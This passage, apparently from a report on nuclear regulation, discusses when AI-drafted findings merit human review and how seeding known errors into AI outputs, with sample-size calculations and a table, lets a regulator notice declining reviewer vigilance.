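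A regulator would also struggle to obtain reliable confidence scores. The researchers adjusted GPT-4o's scores using about 42,000 statements with known answers, and a regulator is unlikely to have that many nuclear findings already known to be right or wrong. Hazards that the system fails to detect would also have no score.

Better AI will make this kind of selection look more attractive. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best policy would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. A nuclear regulator with a system that good would find it hard to justify human review by average accuracy, and would have to justify it by the harm that the few remaining errors could do.

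### Using seeded errors to notice a decline

A regulator that has chosen its topics still needs to know whether the reviews are working, which it can't tell from the acceptance rate alone. If reviewers accepted 90% of outputs last year and 98% this year, the system may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. Seeded errors help distinguish these explanations because the regulator knows those outputs are wrong.

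The number of seeded errors needed to notice a decline is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of seeded errors that reviewers caught in an earlier period, p₂ is the share they catch now, and n is the number of seeded errors needed in each period. The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level.

| Fall in detection | Seeded errors needed in each period |
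|---|---|
| From 80% to 50% | About 36 |
| From 80% to 60% | About 79 |
| From 80% to 70% | About 290 |
| From 80% to 75% | About 1,090 |

A regulator that seeds 5% of 400 findings a year has only 20 seeded errors a year. To detect a fall from 80% to 60% in the share that reviewers catch, it would need about four years of results from before the fall and another four from after it. A department of 40 reviewers who each receive one seeded error a month would have 480 a year. It could detect a fall from 80% to 70% by comparing two periods of about seven months, but it would still learn little about any individual reviewer.

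A small regulator could use a cruder alarm. If it has good evidence that its reviewers normally catch 80% of seeded errors, it could investigate whenever they catch 12 or fewer out of 20. A result that low would occur about 3% of the time if detection had not declined, and about 58% of the time if it had fallen to 60%. The regulator would miss many declines in any one year, but it would probably notice a lasting one within two or three years.

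The regulator can also use seeded errors to estimate the detection rates for the targeting rule, if it randomly assigns some findings to each kind of review. It would need about 150 seeded errors in each group to confirm that blind-first review raises detection from 60% to 75%. To confirm a rise from 60% to 64%, it would need about 2,300 in each group, which is probably more than any single regulator could manage. In both groups, an error should count as caught only if the final decision is right, so it doesn't count if a reviewer notes the error in their initial assessment but drops it after seeing the automated output.

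All these calculations assume that the seeded errors stay equally hard to find. The regulator should therefore keep the same mix of easy and hard errors from year to year, because a switch to easier ones could hide a decline in reviewers' performance. Almost anyone should notice a test reactor with thirty times the permitted power, but noticing an operating range in place of a safety limit requires a proper check. Real mistakes in AI drafts are a good basis for seeded errors. To test for omission errors, the regulator could remove a correct warning from the output.

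The number of seeded errors can affect how carefully people check. If 2% of outputs are wrong and the regulator adds errors to another 5%, reviewers will see wrong output 3.5 times as often. This may keep them alert, which is useful. But the regulator can't assume that they would catch the same share of errors if the seeding stopped, or that colleagues who never receive seeded errors are equally careful.
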